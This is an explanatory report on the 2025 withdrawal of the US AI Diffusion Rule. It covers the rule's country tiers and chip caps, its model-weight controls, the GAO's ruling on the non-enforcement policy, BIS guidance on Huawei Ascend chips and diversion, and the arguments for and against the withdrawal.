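# The 2025 withdrawal of the US AI Diffusion Rule, the export guidance issued with it, and the rule that followed

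## What did the AI Diffusion Rule require, and how was it withdrawn?

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a US export regulation, in its final week in January 2025. The rule extended license requirements for the most powerful artificial intelligence chips to every country and brought the trained parameters of some AI models under export control. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace it, and would not enforce it in the meantime. The announcement did not remove the rule's text from the Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation of US agency rules, and the text was still there in May 2026.

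The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), both wrote the rule and withdrew it. An export licence is BIS's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. Whether a sale needs one depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use. The EAR also apply to goods already abroad. Sending a controlled server from Malaysia to Indonesia is a re-export, and selling it to another company inside Malaysia is an in-country transfer; either can need BIS's permission. Under the foreign direct product rule, even a chip made in Taiwan can fall under the EAR if US technology, software or equipment was used to make it. For some shipments, BIS offers a licence exception, which lets an exporter ship without applying for a licence if it meets the stated conditions.

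Advanced AI chips, for these purposes, are chips above the performance limits in classification 3A090, and computers containing them, which have their own classification, 4A090. The limits rest mainly on total processing performance (TPP), and the formula stands in the text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Take the operations per second that a chip can perform at its theoretical peak, in trillions, and multiply by the bit length of the numbers that go in. A chip that manages 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that manages 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. A score of 4,800 puts a chip in the top class, 3A090.a, the one to which the new worldwide licence applied. (A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 lands there too if it packs that performance into a small enough area.)

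Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, performs roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. This gives it a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit. The H100 figures below are the rule's TPP figures divided by 15,800. The law firm Perkins Coie uses the same conversion rate in its client note, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

### Three groups of countries

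Before January 2025, BIS required licences for these chips only for China and other destinations it considered risky, including much of the Middle East and Central Asia. The AI Diffusion Rule extended the requirement worldwide. BIS said that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy controlled chips, and that a universal requirement would let the US government see where the chips were, who held them and what they were used for. Its larger aim was to influence where the most advanced AI models could be made, by controlling where the very large clusters of chips needed to train them could be built.

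A universal licence requirement would have been unworkable without exceptions, and most of the rule sets out those exceptions. BIS sorted countries into three groups.

The first group was the United States and 18 partners: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. BIS chose places whose governments had measures against diversion (the movement of legally exported chips to someone who could not lawfully receive them) and whose companies it believed would use advanced AI in the common interest of the US and its allies. A company could buy chips without a licence if it, its headquarters and its ultimate parent were all located in these places. It had to certify that it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent outsiders enough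 computing power to train a model that the rule controlled. Sellers had to file the certificate with BIS only for buyers whose purchases reached 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s.

The most restricted destinations were Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo and include China. BIS continued to presume that it would deny license applications for exports to these destinations, and to companies headquartered there but operating elsewhere.

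All other countries, including India, Poland, Switzerland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, fell in a middle group. A buyer in this group could receive a limited quantity of chips each year under a licence exception for low processing performance, with the exporter notifying BIS. The exception was meant to let ordinary commerce continue, and BIS set the quantity well below what training a frontier model would need. Larger orders needed a licence. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed to a country reached a cap covering 2025 to 2027, and would refuse further licences after that. A government that gave the US government security assurances could have its country's cap raised by up to 100%.

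| Limit for the middle group | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per calendar year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country, 2025–2027, by licence | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One country, 2025–2027, after government assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One nationally validated company in one country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One nationally validated company in one country, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
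| One nationally validated company in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The last three rows belong to a separate scheme. A validated end user is a company that BIS has vetted in advance, so suppliers can ship to it without a new licence each time. BIS had opened this status to data centres in October 2024, and the AI Diffusion Rule split it into two types. A *national* validated end user could come from anywhere outside the embargoed group and needed a separate authorisation for each country in which it built. Its allowance grew every quarter through 2026 and did not count against the country's cap, and several such companies could operate side by side. BIS set the allowances to keep each company's cluster about twelve months, or one generation of models, behind the size it expected frontier training to need.

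A *universal* validated end user had to come from the United States or one of the 18 partners. With a single authorisation, it could build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed group if it kept at least 75% of its AI computing power in those 19 places and put no more than 7% in any one country beyond them. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. BIS said the scheme would let US developers build abroad, which it thought they might need to do to keep their lead, while keeping the largest clusters in places where it had more trust in the security.

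To qualify for validation, a company's data centres had to meet the controls that US agencies require of cloud providers handling their most sensitive unclassified data. Server halls could have no windows, and guards had to patrol around the clock unless there was an intrusion-detection system with a fifteen-minute response. Companies had to remove advanced chips and networking equipment from the embargoed group from their supply chains. National applicants also had to explain how they would verify that chips had not left the country, for instance by measuring how long signals took to reach nearby secure servers.

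By 2027, one validated company could have held more than six times as much computing power in a country as all that country's unvalidated buyers could obtain under the basic cap. In practice, the cap would have pushed large projects into the validated schemes rather than set a ceiling on a country's AI industry, and BIS itself wrote that the allocations would encourage companies to qualify. How freely a middle-group country could grow would have depended on how readily BIS granted validated status and on diplomacy, since the guidelines tied national validation to an arrangement between that country's government and the US government.

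### The control on model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Anyone with a copy can run the model and can more easily remove its developer's safeguards. BIS created a new classification, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations, and required a licence to export them to any destination. These were the first export controls on AI model weights, according to *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, a note on the withdrawal by the law firm Steptoe.

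BIS based the threshold on training computation, as a stand-in for capability, because more computation tends to yield a better model. It left room for a better measure later. It did not set the threshold below 10^26 because weights from smaller training runs were already on servers around the world and foreign developers offered comparable models, so controlling those weights would have achieved little. BIS expected models above the threshold to make dangerous activities, such as developing weapons, significantly easier.

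BIS exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. It knew of none above the threshold, and it judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, reasoning that nobody would have cause to steal the weights of a weaker model. The effective threshold would therefore have risen whenever a stronger open model appeared.

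For the remaining weights, BIS would presume denial of a licence for any recipient headquartered outside the United States and the 18 partners. It reasoned that a single stolen copy of a set of weights, unlike bulky and countable chips, can spread everywhere and cannot be recalled. Companies from the 19 listed places could receive weights under a licence exception, and could store them anywhere outside the embargoed group if the facility met security standards. These included dedicated storage devices and a limit on how fast data could leave through any interface that reached the weights.

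The control also covered weights that a foreign developer trained abroad on chips subject to the EAR. BIS warned American cloud companies to treat a request to train such a model as a red flag if it came from the US subsidiary of a company from outside the 19 places, since the weights might go to the parent without a licence. The rule placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or a programming interface, because the weights stay on the developer's servers.

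### A withdrawal by press release

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the agency has considered public comments. It took effect on 13 January 2025 and appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, and until 15 January 2026 to meet some of the data-centre security standards. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) also accepted comments until 15 May 2025, and its docket received 67.

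The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the withdrawal two days before that deadline in a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation, imposed burdensome requirements on companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, called the previous administration's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised to share American AI technology with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. In the same release, BIS introduced three guidance documents, on Huawei's chips, the use of US chips to train Chinese models, and diversion.

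BIS gave no figures to support these reasons. The complaint about second-tier status is fair, given which countries were in the middle group. The burden is harder to judge. BIS estimated in January that the rule would add 800 submissions to its paperwork, but that estimate leaves out what it would have cost to rebuild a data centre to the required standard or to lose a sale once a country had reached its cap.

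When BIS issued the press release, the only immediate change was that Kessler instructed enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. Despite its title, the release did not repeal the rule, because an agency has to publish another regulation to do that. BIS acknowledged this in the release, writing that it planned to publish a regulation "formalizing the rescission" and would issue a replacement later.

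The department "announced" a rescission in the web version of its release, dated 13 May, but "initiated" one in a PDF version dated 12 May. Akin Gump's alert *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) used "initiated" on 13 May, and three days later the firm added a note that BIS had published an updated release, so "initiated" may well have been the earlier wording. News coverage, such as Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls*, went further than either version and reported that the department had already rescinded the rule. "Initiated" was certainly more accurate, because a year later the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and the government's regulatory agenda listed the rescission as a planned action.

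### The Government Accountability Office's decision

On 19 November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to strike the rule down. Commerce had not sent the announcement to Congress or the Comptroller General.

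Commerce replied in January 2026 that there was nothing to send. It relied on a test that federal courts use to decide when someone may sue an agency, under which an action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. Commerce argued that the press release only opened a rulemaking process, and that the instruction to staff was only public notice of how BIS would use its enforcement discretion.

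GAO answered on 12 May 2026 in decision B-337935, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It rejected the courts' test as irrelevant because the Act concerns Congress's oversight of agencies, not a private party's right to sue. It then considered the two parts of the announcement separately. GAO sided with Commerce on the planned rescission. Repealing the rule would take several formal steps, and Commerce had taken none of them, so there was not yet a final action for GAO to review.

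GAO concluded, however, that the non-enforcement policy was a final decision and met the legal definition of a rule. BIS had not presented the policy as a draft or asked for comments on it. The policy applied to every company that the AI Diffusion Rule covered, and it had future effect.

That left the Act's exceptions, and the only serious obstacle among them was that an agency need not submit rules about its own procedures if they do not substantially affect outsiders. Commerce pointed to earlier decisions in which GAO had applied this exception to changes in enforcement. The closest parallel is probably a 2024 decision, which GAO itself discussed, about a twelve-month grace period for student-loan borrowers. GAO had found no duty to submit that policy because borrowers still owed their payments, interest still accrued, and penalties would return when the period ended. GAO distinguished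 the AI Diffusion Rule, even though it also remained law, because Commerce was behaving as if the rule had gone rather than postponing enforcement. Commerce even described the rule's requirements in the past tense, and the duties to obtain licences and file reports no longer operated in practice. Commerce had also told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which weakened its case that outsiders would not be substantially affected.

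The decision had little visible effect. GAO cannot force an agency to comply, and the law firm Pillsbury reported afterwards that BIS had neither submitted the press release to Congress nor said whether it would. Submitting it would have been risky for the administration, because a disapproval resolution, if enacted, would have cancelled the non-enforcement policy and left the AI Diffusion Rule in place.

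The decision worsened a problem for exporters. BIS had promised not to enforce the rule, but it was still law, and the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation, so a later administration could take a different view. Pillsbury also saw possible complications under General Prohibition 10, the EAR provision that forbids dealing in an item while knowing that it is tied to a violation. The firm thought companies could argue that they had relied on the press release, but it still suggested that they keep checking their transactions against the rule.

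## What did the May 2025 guidance say about Huawei chips and the diversion of US chips?

The most disputed of the three guidance documents that BIS issued with the withdrawal was also based on General Prohibition 10. In it, BIS warned companies everywhere that using Huawei's Ascend chips, China's main alternative to Nvidia's, could break US law. The other two, on model training and diversion, concerned American chips. In all three, BIS was interpreting existing rules, not issuing new ones, and telling companies what it would assume they knew from then on.

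### How using a Huawei chip could break US law

General Prohibition 10, set out in BIS's *General prohibitions and determination of applicability*, bars anyone from buying, selling, financing, storing, using, transporting or servicing an item subject to the EAR if they know that someone has violated the regulations, or is about to, in connection with it. This applies even if the buyer took no part in the violation, and no licence exception is available.

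To apply General Prohibition 10 to a chip that a Chinese company designed and sold, BIS has to bring the chip under US law and find a violation in its history. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) makes this argument as follows.

1. The Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D exceed the 3A090 performance limits. BIS thinks it likely that Huawei designed them with certain US software or technology, that the factory used equipment derived from such technology, or both.
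2. If so, the foreign direct product rule makes the chips subject to the EAR.
3. Someone then needed a licence to send the design files to the factory, and again to send the finished chips back to the designer. A licence may also have been necessary because of who took part. Huawei is on the Entity List, BIS's list of companies that cannot receive controlled goods without permission.
4. Unless BIS granted those licences, making the chips probably involved a violation, and General Prohibition 10 applies to anyone who knowingly deals in them afterwards.

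The three Ascend models are only examples. BIS applied the same reasoning to any chip above the 3A090 limits from a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country in Group D:5.

BIS published no evidence for any of these steps. It did not identify a factory, a machine or a shipment, and it relied on words like "likely" and "high probability". This matters less than one might expect, because "knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability. By announcing that the probability was high, BIS was trying to make everyone aware of it. Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, concluded that the notice effectively satisfies the knowledge requirement, so a company that cannot show BIS authorised a chip's production may be liable. (Peter Lichtenbaum, now a lawyer in private practice, used to be the assistant secretary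 of commerce for export administration.)

Knowledge is only one element, though. General Prohibition 10 applies only to items "subject to the EAR", and whether a chip qualifies depends on how its makers produced it, whatever the buyer believed. In a contested case, BIS would presumably need evidence about the software or machines they used. The defendant could try to show that a licence existed, or that the makers used no US technology. Crowell & Moring's alert *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) treats the presumption as one that companies can overcome, but with difficulty.

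BIS told companies to ask their supplier, before doing anything with such a chip, whether authorisation existed both to transfer the production technology to the factory and to return the chip. A data centre already running the chips would have to stop until it had that confirmation, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* (2025). Few Chinese suppliers seem likely to provide it. The only exception is for people who obtain a chip solely to analyse its capabilities, for instance by destructive testing. BIS limited this to the capabilities of "an individual IC" (integrated circuit), so a company that bought a rack of Ascend servers to try out on its own work could probably not rely on it.

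Under BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, a wilful violation carries a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose civil fines without proving wilfulness, and can cut a company off from goods subject to the EAR. Losing access to those goods could be worse than a fine for a cloud company that runs mostly on Nvidia chips.

BIS used General Prohibition 10 in a similar way in 2022, when it published a list of aircraft that had flown into Russia and Belarus in apparent violation of US controls. After that, anyone who serviced a listed aircraft could hardly claim not to know about the apparent violation. Lichtenbaum sees the same logic in the Huawei guidance. But BIS had more specific evidence in 2022, because it had identified flights by the individual aircraft it listed. With the Ascend chips, it presumed a violation for the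 whole class, based on a general belief about how Chinese companies make them.

### The change of wording

In its original press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip 'Anywhere' Breaks Its Rules* (2025). Within days, BIS replaced this with a milder statement about "alerting industry to the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models.

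The first wording misstated the law. Use alone does not violate General Prohibition 10, because the user must know of a violation and BIS may in principle have licensed the chip's production. A researcher in Brazil who rented computing time with no idea which chips were running the job would not be in breach. The second wording allows for those conditions.

The revision left the geographic scope unchanged. In the guidance itself, BIS still addressed "all persons and companies in the United States and abroad", and it kept the presumption against the Ascend chips. A cautious lawyer would therefore give much the same advice under either version, and Crowell & Moring still told clients after the change that the guidance "amounts to prohibitions". China's Commerce Ministry complained on 19 May that Washington had changed the wording but not the substance, according to the Chinese state broadcaster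 CGTN (2025). The ministry was largely correct about the practical effect.

### When does training a Chinese company's model need a licence?

Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or parent company in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company operates. A Chinese company could still rent these chips in another company's data centre. In the second May document, a policy statement, BIS (2025) addressed such rentals through its "catch-all" controls, which require a licence when a company knows that its goods or services will support certain forbidden uses, in this case weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence.

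BIS described three situations in which a licence might be necessary:

- A supplier ships chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.
- Someone transfers chips that a cloud provider already has, which includes changing their end use or end user, knowing that the recipient will use them for such training.
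- An American person or company provides support or services, knowing that these may assist such training.

All three also require knowledge that the model will serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose or user, a condition that appears in the sentence before the list. On that reading, a Malaysian data centre operator could train a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer without a licence under these controls, even if it knew who the customer was.

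The law firm Miller & Chevalier warned that BIS might impute knowledge to cloud providers, because it had now put them on notice that Chinese customers might be training models for such purposes. That argument would be weaker than the one about Huawei's chips. BIS claimed a high probability of a violation in the production of Ascend chips, but wrote only that access to US chips for training "has the potential" to enable military uses. A potential use by Chinese companies in general falls well short of a high probability that a particular customer intends one. Even so, Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* advised companies to actively confirm that no such use was planned.

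The press release announced a warning about both training Chinese models and running them after training (inference), but the policy statement covers only training. BIS did not impose a broader licence requirement for remote access until November 2026.

BIS also threatened to put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support these military uses, even if the companies had broken no rule. Crowell & Moring compared this to a "secondary sanction", a penalty on a company in a third country for dealings that US law does not directly forbid. A data-centre operator that depends on American chips has more reason to fear being listed than to fear the catch-all controls, because BIS could list it without proving what it knew.

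### The red flags, applied to one sale

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains 11 warning signs and seven checks for new customers and cloud providers. A hypothetical sale shows how an exporter would use them. Selat Cloud, incorporated in Malaysia in 2024, asks an American manufacturer for 1,250 servers, each with eight Nvidia H100s. Because BIS is not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, the manufacturer does not need a licence in May 2025 just because the servers are going to Malaysia. Whether it needs one depends on who Selat is and what it will do with the servers.

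The first red flag is that Selat bought no advanced AI chips before October 2022, when the US began restricting them. Selat did not exist then, and the same is true of every new data-centre company, so this flag cannot mean much by itself. The manufacturer also finds that Selat's English website describes a Malaysian start-up while the Chinese version mentions a group in Shenzhen. The delivery address belongs to a freight forwarder, and Selat will not say where it plans to install the servers. All of these are on BIS's list. Another red flag on the list is a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power, cooling and space, because servers ordered for a building that cannot run them are probably going somewhere else.

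The manufacturer should then check when Selat was incorporated and who owns it, tell Selat that the servers are subject to US law, and obtain a certificate naming the end user and the intended use. It should also get a written statement from the data centre that Selat is allowed to operate there and that the site can run the equipment. BIS recommends a site visit or an independent audit to confirm this. BIS also asks for extra scrutiny of data centres at or above 10 megawatts. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so Selat's order would need roughly 12.5 megawatts before cooling.

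If the Shenzhen group is Selat's parent, the sale needs a licence because the parent is headquartered in China, and BIS would probably refuse to grant one.

The case is harder if Selat is Malaysian-owned and wants to rent its servers to a Chinese AI company. Under the policy statement, the manufacturer needs a licence only if it knows of a weapons or military-intelligence purpose. But BIS suggests that sellers ask cloud providers to attest that they are not providing access for training models on behalf of *any* company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, and says it may be a red flag if a provider is unwilling. BIS was, in effect, encouraging sellers to screen out business that the regulations did not prohibit. Many would do so, since Crowell & Moring warned that BIS could hold a failure to update compliance policies against a company in a later case.

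Most of the evidence in this process comes from the customer, and a front company can sign a certificate as easily as an honest one. A site visit is much harder to fake, but BIS made it a best practice rather than a requirement, and set no schedule for visits after delivery to check that the servers are still there.

### China's warning and Malaysia's retraction

The Huawei guidance came out just after US and Chinese negotiators had agreed in Geneva to cut tariffs. On 19 May Beijing accused Washington of undermining that agreement, Fortune (2025) reported. Two days later the Commerce Ministry warned that anyone who implemented or helped implement the US measures might be violating China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. That law gives Beijing wide discretion to punish companies for obeying foreign restrictions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying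 With US Guidance* (2025).

This created conflicting demands on companies with business in both countries. A bank risks punishment in the US if it finances a purchase of Ascend chips, and in China if it follows the guidance and refuses. The ministry's statement was only a warning, but a year later the ministry went further in a dispute over US sanctions on five Chinese refineries. Debevoise & Plimpton's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) describes an order of 2 May 2026 forbidding compliance with those sanctions, the first issued under blocking rules that China adopted in 2021. The order did not concern chips, but it makes the 2025 warning more credible.

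On 19 May, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would be the first to activate Ascend-powered servers "at national scale", with 3,000 units by 2026. Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025) reported that the government distanced itself from this a day later. Teo's office withdrew the remarks without explanation. The trade ministry then denied any government involvement in the project, which it attributed to Huawei and the firm Skyvast, according to The Star's *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies* (2025). The ministry also reaffirmed Malaysia's sovereign right to make its own policy.

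No Malaysian official gave a reason for the retraction, so it cannot be firmly attributed to the guidance, though the timing makes American pressure a plausible explanation. There may not have been a sale to cancel. Malay Mail (2025) reported that Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none.

### Does the guidance reach too far?

A company in Jakarta could buy Ascend chips from a Chinese seller and use them in Indonesia without involving any US person or moving the chips through the United States. As Crowell & Moring observed, the only US connection is BIS's assertion that the foreign direct product rule applies. A natural objection is that this connection is too weak to justify threatening prison.

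BIS can reply that it already regulates foreign-made goods on this basis, and that large foreign companies pay penalties when they break the rules. In June 2026, BIS (2026) announced a $36 million settlement with the German company Bosch, which had supplied about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and software to Huawei and its affiliates. BIS also enforces its rules on transactions inside China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Fines Exyte $1.5 Million for Unlicensed Transfers to China's SMIC* (2026) describes a penalty on Exyte, another German company, whose Shanghai affiliate had caused the transfer of controlled equipment to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker.

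These cases support the general principle better than they support its use against Ascend buyers. A settlement carries less legal weight than a court ruling. Bosch was also selling its own products, whose origins it could investigate, to a company on a public list. The buyer in Jakarta would have to find out which software Huawei used and how Huawei's manufacturer equipped the factory. The presumption will also become less accurate if Chinese companies replace American software and equipment with their own, and BIS set out no procedure for showing that a chip was made without American software and equipment.

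BIS's position is weakest on items other than the chips themselves. Lichtenbaum reports that BIS officials told industry groups that General Prohibition 10 would apply to a company supplying any item for a third party to build into a server containing an Ascend chip, or supplying software updates that support the chip. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis unclear, because the prohibition concerns dealings in the item connected with the violation, and a supplier of memory or cables is dealing in a different item. That seems right for memory and cables. It is less clear-cut for software updates, since the prohibition covers anyone who would "otherwise service" the chip "in whole or in part".

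No court has ruled on these questions. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public enforcement case based on the Huawei guidance and no later revision of it, although BIS had said it would update the list of chips as needed. BIS has penalized other violations, reporting about $324 million in penalties for 2025, up from about $16 million the year before. But nearly all of its chip cases at the start of 2026 concerned goods going to SMIC, according to the research company Kharon.

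The case with the most similar reasoning is probably the one reported in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Fines US Chip Firm $4.25M for Illegally Forwarding Product Samples* (2025). Alpha and Omega Semiconductor admitted 15 violations over samples it shipped to its own facility in China, which passed them on to Huawei. For 11 of these, BIS relied on the company's "reason to know", including its awareness of a high probability of a violation. BIS is evidently willing to use that standard, but in this case it applied it to an American company sending goods to Huawei. Most Ascend users are presumably in China, where US investigators can do little. The guidance has more force against companies elsewhere that also need American chips, and they may avoid Ascend even if BIS never brings a case.

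## Was withdrawing the rule the right decision?

The AI Diffusion Rule's caps never took effect, so nobody can observe what they would have done. Events since May 2025 have undercut some predictions on both sides, and it is still arguable whether BIS should have withdrawn the rule. The way BIS withdrew it is easier to judge, because it left exporters and even some officials unsure for a year whether the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could buy the best American chips without a licence.

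Companies that sell chips and cloud services mostly opposed the rule, though they disagreed about what should replace it. Nvidia said in January 2025 that the rule would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security" and called for a return to the policies of the first Trump administration. Oracle's Glueck (2025) argued in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* for controlling only high-risk uses, such as weapons design and frontier models, and buyers of very large numbers of chips. Microsoft, in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (February 2025), asked the government to drop the caps and the second tier of countries but keep the security standards for data centres. The Semiconductor Industry Association's president complained in *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025) that the government had rushed out a major change without proper input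 from industry. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) recommended shelving the rule and starting afresh.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wanted the rule kept and made stricter. In *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), it asked BIS to lower the number of chips a middle-group buyer could get without a licence, and asked for more money for enforcement. It also proposed letting middle-group countries with secure data centres obtain more chips through agreements between governments. Senators Warren and Rounds (2025), a Democrat and a Republican, took a position in between. They called the old rule overly complicated, but wanted its replacement to keep most of the computing power for frontier training in the United States.

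These positions fit the companies' interests. A cap reduces Nvidia's and Oracle's sales, while Anthropic sells no chips and competes with Chinese model developers. That is a reason to check their claims, several of which can now be compared with what happened.

### Would buyers have turned to Huawei?

Critics of the caps argued that a country unable to buy enough American chips would buy Chinese ones. Glueck wrote that the rule would shrink the global chip market for US companies by 80% and hand it to China, but did not show how to calculate that figure. Microsoft compared the situation to 5G, where Chinese suppliers rose quickly a decade ago. It also said customers in the middle group already doubted they could get the capacity they would need.

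But Huawei had few chips to sell. Kessler, the official who withdrew the rule, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. Nvidia's chief executive said it had sold 1.3 million chips of the H100's generation to four American cloud companies in 2024. If ten capped countries had each wanted 50,000 chips beyond their allowance, they would have needed 500,000 in total, two and a half times Kessler's upper estimate of Huawei's 2025 output. Huawei reported no Ascend sales even in Malaysia, where a large project had seemed close.

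Supply may grow. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. But a production plan is not a record of exports, and China's own demand comes first. Even Chinese military units continued to seek Nvidia chips while running more Huawei processors, according to procurement documents that The New York Times reported on and that FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) discusses. (FDD, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, is a Washington research institute that favours tighter controls.)

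So the prediction of a quick switch to Huawei looks wrong for 2025 to 2027, the period the first caps covered. A slower shift is more plausible. A government planning its computing supply for the next ten years might start looking for other suppliers as soon as Washington sets a limit, even if the alternatives are poor today. Brookings expected countries such as India, Brazil and the UAE to invest in supply chains outside US jurisdiction. That would take years, so much would have depended on whether BIS raised the caps after 2027.

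Countries could also have moved away from American AI without buying Chinese chips. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that the rule's exemption for models with published weights gave middle-group countries a reason to favour open models, and that China was presenting itself as a patron of open models through companies such as DeepSeek. Huawei's limited chip production does not address this risk.

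### Would caps have reduced smuggling?

Glueck called fears of diversion "unfounded", arguing that suppliers track chips closely and American cloud companies monitor the ones they own. Anthropic called smuggling a major threat and cited documented cases worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Its examples included processors hidden in a false pregnancy bump and others packed with live lobsters.

Estimates of chip smuggling into China are rough, but they do not support Glueck's general claim. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in June 2025, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to infer the total from reported cases and other indirect signs. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion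 worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in the previous three months. Glueck's claim is better supported for chips inside American companies' own data centres. The danger comes mainly from resellers and little-known new companies.

The rule would have made smugglers' work harder in some ways. BIS would have learned from licence applications who was buying, and national caps would have limited how many licensed chips could enter a country and then be smuggled out. But each middle-group buyer could still have obtained about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Anthropic valued that many chips at roughly $40 million and warned that smugglers could split their orders to stay below the limit. About 82 front companies using their full allowance could have bought 140,000 chips in a year. That is a lot of companies to set up and run, and exporters would have had to notify BIS of the sales, but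 Anthropic reported that Chinese firms were creating shell companies quickly.

Anthropic also said that Chinese firms were stockpiling chips before the compliance date of 15 May 2025. If so, they expected the rule to make buying harder. On balance, the rule probably would have reduced smuggling, but nobody has a sound basis for estimating by how much. Its licence-free allowance was a weakness, and the reduction would also have depended on how many inspectors BIS could send to check where the chips were.

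### Did the ranking of countries harm relations?

There is good evidence that the rule irritated US partners. It left 17 of the European Union's 27 members outside the most trusted group, and the European Commission publicly objected on the day the Biden administration announced it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that leaders of countries such as Poland were asking why they had been "relegated". He had just been in Warsaw to announce a $700 million expansion with Poland's prime minister. Poland's exclusion from the top group was awkward to defend because the administration was urging Europe to buy more American goods at the time.

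Irritation does not prove that the rule did lasting damage, though. CSIS thought the greater risk was that countries would slowly reduce their dependence on Washington, and did not expect open rebellion. The four months between publication and withdrawal were too short to detect such a gradual shift. Supporters of the rule could also reply that a government that trusts some buyers more than others has to distinguish between countries somehow, and that Washington could have moved individual countries to a higher tier. Anthropic's proposal for agreements between governments would have made such moves easier.

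BIS continued to distinguish between partners after the withdrawal. The November 2026 rule adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Microsoft had listed Singapore and Indonesia among the American friends treated unfairly by the old rule. Poland and Switzerland have gained from the withdrawal, but Singapore's benefit lasted about eighteen months.

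Still, one of the better arguments for replacing the rule was that in 2025 BIS had put some 150 places in a single middle group, so a NATO member such as Poland faced the same basic cap as a country known for transshipment. In 2026, by contrast, BIS gave a specific reason for singling out the five countries.

### Where would the largest data centres have gone?

The rule's supporters worried that AI infrastructure would move abroad, as semiconductor and solar panel production had. Warren and Rounds noted that the US share of chip production had fallen from 37% in 1990 to 12%, and warned that foreign subsidies were already attracting data centres. The rule would have countered this by allowing validated American companies to place only a limited share of their computing power abroad.

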